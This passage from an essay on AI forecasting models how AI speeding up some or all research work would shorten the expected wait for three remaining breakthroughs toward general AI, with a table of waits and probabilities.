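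Ord's reasoning suggests that knowing how AI advances would settle the disagreement. If it advances mostly through many small adjustments that researchers can test, current models may already be able to supply a lot of them. If it depends on rare ideas, such as the original proposal to build intelligence from networks of simple units, then models' progress on problems people have already stated is a poor guide to whether they can make the breakthroughs. Machine learning lies between mathematics and the search for new theories in how easily ideas can be tested. An experiment can show that a new network design works, but a large experiment takes far more time and money than checking a proof.

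### What a faster rate does to the forecast

In the constant-rate model, three missing breakthroughs at one every 14 years would take an average of 42 years to arrive, or 14 years if AI tripled the rate.

That assumes AI speeds up every part of the work. If it speeds up only half, for example the proofs and calculations, while choosing the right concepts takes as long as before, each breakthrough takes an average of 7 years for the unchanged half plus 7/3 years for the other. That is about 9.3 years each, or 28 years for all three. If AI did its half instantly, all three would still take an average of 21 years. The table assumes the change happens at once and shortens every wait by the same proportion.

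| Effect of AI on the work | Average wait for three breakthroughs | Chance of all three within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42 years | 17% |
| Half of it goes three times as fast | 28 years | 36% |
| Half of it takes no time | 21 years | 54% |
| All of it goes three times as fast | 14 years | 80% |
| Nine tenths of it goes ten times as fast | 8 years | 98% |

The share of the work that AI speeds up can matter more than how much faster it makes that share. Doing half of the work instantly would only double the overall speed, which is less than the gain from doing all of it three times as fast. The results of 2026 are strong evidence about speed but much weaker evidence about the share, because people had already done part of the work by choosing the problems.

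The chance of having all three breakthroughs within 20 years also depends on when the acceleration starts. If AI triples the speed of all the work starting now, the chance is 80%, but if the tripling starts ten years from now, it is 54%. AI can shorten the wait for general AI only to the extent that systems short of general AI can do the remaining work. If only general AI can invent new frameworks, that ability will come too late to bring general AI any closer.
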